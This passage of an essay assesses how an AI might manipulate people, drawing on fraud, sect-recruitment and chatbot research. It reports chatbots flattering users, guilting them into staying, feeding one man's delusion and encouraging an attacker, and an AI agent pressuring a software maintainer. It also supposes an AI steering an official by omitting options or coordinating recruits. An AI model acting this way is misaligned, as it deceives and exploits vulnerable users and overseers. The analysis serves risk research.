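Choosing the right people makes the AI fifty times as successful for the same number of complaints, so the danger depends on both how well it picks people and how well it argues. Personal information barely helped the AI tailor its arguments in Hackenburg's experiments, but they didn't test whether it could predict who would give in.

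Fraudsters already face this problem. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that fraudsters waste time on every target who never pays. In his model, making potential victims ten times rarer can reduce the number a fraudster finds a thousandfold. He argues that this is why emails promising a share of a Nigerian fortune are so implausible. Sceptics delete them, so the fraudster spends his time only on the most credulous people. An AI can be less choosy because it loses almost nothing in a long chat with someone who never pays, although that person can still report it.

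### Who joins a sect

In the 1970s many people believed that the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, could brainwash young people in a weekend. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this by tracking the church's recruits in Britain. She obtained a complete list of British members, interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time (Barker, 2011).

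Most people who attended a workshop never joined. According to The Spectator's 1984 review of *The Making of a Moonie*, only 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and only 4% were full-time members two years later. An old version of Wikipedia's article on the book quotes a writer who put the share at less than one in 200 among everyone who had visited a centre.

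These figures are strong evidence against brainwashing, but a persuader might be very pleased with them. Four in every hundred guests gave up years of their lives after a weekend with strangers. The guests were not typical of the public, though, because most people would have turned down the invitation.

*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a 1980 study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, reports the results of psychological tests given to guests at the church's 21-day workshops in the United States. The 71% who left after the first two days had felt less warmly towards the group and accepted less of its creed than those who stayed. The 9% who eventually joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who stayed beyond two days but then dropped out. Friends and family may therefore have protected some guests whom the church had already partly convinced, though the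 study was small.

### Who loses money to fraud

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, said people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Fraudsters posing as businesses, often banks, took nearly $1 billion of this, and those posing as government officials took about $920 million. According to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026), the agency received more than a million reports of such scams, but most involved no financial loss.

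Losses to romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to be a friend or lover, rose by 22%. The FTC (2026) gives the total for 2025 as $1.48 million, but this must be a misprint for billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* reports losses of more than $1.16 billion in the first nine months of that year.

The average loss in romance scams is much higher than the typical loss. In the third quarter of 2025, about 11,200 people reported losing $398 million, an average of roughly $35,500 each, but the median loss was $2,218. The half who lost the least therefore lost at most about $12 million in total, or 3% of the money, so nearly all the money came from the other half.

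The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects its own reports, recorded lower losses for the same year, with $929 million for romance scams and $798 million for government impersonation. Both agencies miss victims who tell nobody. Reported fraud losses are therefore only a fraction of the real total, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

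No single type of person falls for fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion of the nearly $21 billion lost to internet crime that year. This is partly because older people tend to have more to lose. But a trade survey in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* found that younger, richer and college-educated people were the most exposed to scams. Monica Whitty (2018) found that victims of romance scams tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women and were more impulsive than other people. In a survey of people who had reported scams, Marti DeLiema and colleagues (2019) found that about half had never engaged with the fraudster and nearly a quarter had lost money. Those who lost money were more likely to be socially isolated, much like the people who joined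 the Unification Church.

Some people are defrauded repeatedly. Whatever made them vulnerable the first time, such as loneliness or debt, often persists. Fraudsters also sell one another lists of people who have paid, which solves Herley's problem of finding out who is worth approaching. Victims want their money back, and this makes them vulnerable to further fraud. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the IC3 received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about fake lawyers and officials who offered to recover stolen money, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

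### Scams run by AI

In 2025 more than 22,000 complaints to the IC3 mentioned AI, with losses of over $893 million, about 4% of total losses. Victims often cannot tell whether a fraudster used AI, so the true share may be higher. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance scams, mostly in South-East Asian compounds where criminals force trafficked people to write the messages.

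In one scam division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding targets and winning their trust. They collected each target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate and polish messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Forced labour was still cheaper than the software. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money, because they did not want to risk losing weeks of work to a mistake.

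Gressel and colleagues then tested how well an AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. The AI made typing errors, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%. Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

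The gap is about six people. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not experienced criminals, and the two partners recommended different apps. The volunteers also knew they were in a university study, so they could reasonably think an app was safe. The trial shows that an AI can pass as a friend for a week, but installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's pension.

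Shorter scams are easier to test. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people emails designed to get them to click on a link. AI-written emails based on research into each person got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts, while generic emails got 12%. A click alone doesn't harm the victim, but real attacks often begin with one.

AI laboratories test for manipulation too. Google DeepMind added manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers in September 2025, while OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework that April. In tests on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a policy, an investment or a food supplement. About two-thirds talked to the AI and the rest read slanted information cards.

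The AI did best on investments, where people who talked to it were more likely to stake a small bonus on the plan they had chosen. It did worst on supplements, perhaps because its safeguards made it dull to talk to, or because the cards on that subject were unusually persuasive. Results from India mostly differed from those in the other two countries. People's views tended to change less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, so crude manipulation may put people off.

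Even a test this large can easily miss rare victims. Suppose one person in ten thousand would hand over their savings to the AI. The chance that none of the roughly 6,700 people who talked to it is such a person is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^6,700 ≈ 51%

A laboratory would therefore have about an even chance of seeing nobody comply, even if it could ethically make the request. Participants in Akbulut's experiments risked at most a few dollars.

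### Long relationships with chatbots

A chatbot can win people's trust by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot about a real quarrel they had had.

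People who talked to the flattering chatbot felt more strongly that they were in the right than people who talked to a more critical one, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery if it does make people return. In another of the experiments, it made no difference whether people thought the flattering reply came from a human or an AI. However, the critical chatbot may itself have made people doubt themselves, and the researchers measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they actually did.

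Two randomised studies followed people for longer. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different topics for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The assigned versions and topics had smaller and more mixed effects.

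Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, in trials with 3,532 people. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but grew more attached to them, and their wellbeing did not detectably improve. This is better evidence that a chatbot's design can create attachment, because people did not choose which version they got.

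Some companion apps also try to stop users from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something to show them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little in a chat they have just ended, so the extra time may be short. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and the neediest replies made them more inclined to give up the app.

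In rare cases, long conversations with chatbots have accompanied delusions. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that threatened the security of the internet. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and on its advice he tried to warn the authorities. His doubts returned when he asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him the story was almost certainly false. As far as anyone knows, nobody had designed ChatGPT to do this.

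In other cases the chatbot may have made little difference. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. But he was psychotic, and he had been thinking about an attack before he began talking to the chatbot.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million users. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so many users would have such symptoms anyway. However, the estimate does show that a company can search its users' messages for signs of vulnerability. OpenAI did this to protect them, but the same ability would help a persuader choose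 whom to approach.

Researchers have begun to study the conversations themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Chat logs can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a false idea and which of them kept returning to it. But they cannot show what would have happened to the same person without a chatbot, and people whose conversations went badly are more likely to share their logs.

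### People in powerful posts

A persuader can also succeed by influencing one person whose decisions affect many others. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters who had used AI to impersonate senior colleagues on a video call. A romance scammer would need more than 11,000 typical victims to make as much.

An adviser influences people differently from someone who gives a single persuasive talk. After a talk, the listener knows what the speaker wanted, and the effect usually fades. But a minister whose assistant has been right about trade figures and legal deadlines for a year has good reason to believe it on a subject she cannot check. The assistant could then influence her decisions without arguing, by choosing which options to leave out when she asks for three.

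Politicians already consult chatbots. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion. There is no sign that either misled him, and asking two chatbots is safer than relying on one.

Experiments on advice are somewhat reassuring. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) found that advisers lost people's trust quickly by giving bad advice and regained it slowly. But the participants learnt the right answers. A minister may wait years to find out whether advice on pensions was bad, and even then she will not know what would have happened otherwise.

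Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave hundreds of small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on their results. But businesses that had been doing well seemed to improve by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly got about 8% worse. An honest adviser can therefore harm some of the people it advises even when it has no detectable effect on average.

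No published trial has tested an AI that earns a senior official's trust and then abuses it. The closest is probably Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which a chatbot's hidden arguments had very little effect on ordinary users. Those people mostly used the chatbot for other things, whereas a minister who asks what to do about pensions intends to act on the answer.

Humans have shown that the method can work. As president of South Korea, Park Geun-hye let her friend Choi Soon-sil edit her speeches and influence government business, although Choi held no official post. Choi's family had been close to Park since the 1970s. Journalists exposed the arrangement in 2016, parliament impeached Park, and the constitutional court removed her in 2017.

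Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a free program that many computers rely on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He eventually gave Jia Tan control over new releases, and in February 2024 Jia Tan added code that would have let an attacker into many of those computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a few weeks later because logging in took half a second too long. In a 2026 UK government test, an AI agent also pressured a real software maintainer, who refused.

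### Finding, organising and keeping helpers

Sceptics can accept that some people are responsive to persuasion and still doubt that a persuader could do much with them. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot says usually doesn't control a power station. If one employee in ten thousand would hand over a password and only 50 employees know it, there is about a 99.5% chance that none of those 50 would.

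The 10,000 people in the example would also live far apart and not know one another. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan when it attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Only ten men released the gas or drove the cars, but they had the support of an organisation with laboratories, money and strict discipline. An AI could coordinate scattered followers more easily than a human could, since it already talks to all of them. But if it runs on a company's computers, the company may be able to read the instructions it sends.

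Recruits also change their minds. If the 10,000 recruits left at the same rate as people who had stayed in the Unification Church for more than a week, about 4,000 would remain after two years. Someone who leaves can tell the police what the AI asked for, so a plot that takes years is riskier than a fraud that is over in a day. In the PYMNTS survey, nearly two-thirds of victims sent money within 24 hours.

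Banks, colleagues and courts can sometimes stop or undo what a persuaded person does. A bank can delay a large transfer, a company can require a second signature, and a court can cancel a contract signed under undue influence. These checks do not depend on the victim becoming suspicious. But they often come too late, and fraudsters know how to get round them. The scammers in Gressel's study moved their targets to private messaging apps early on, to isolate them and to avoid the safeguards on social media. The Arup employee thought he was already talking to his colleagues.

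The checks also work best when the people involved have different sources of advice. Brooks escaped his delusion by asking a second chatbot. If a finance director, her deputy and the bank all relied on the same AI system to judge whether a payment was genuine, a single fault in it could mislead all three.
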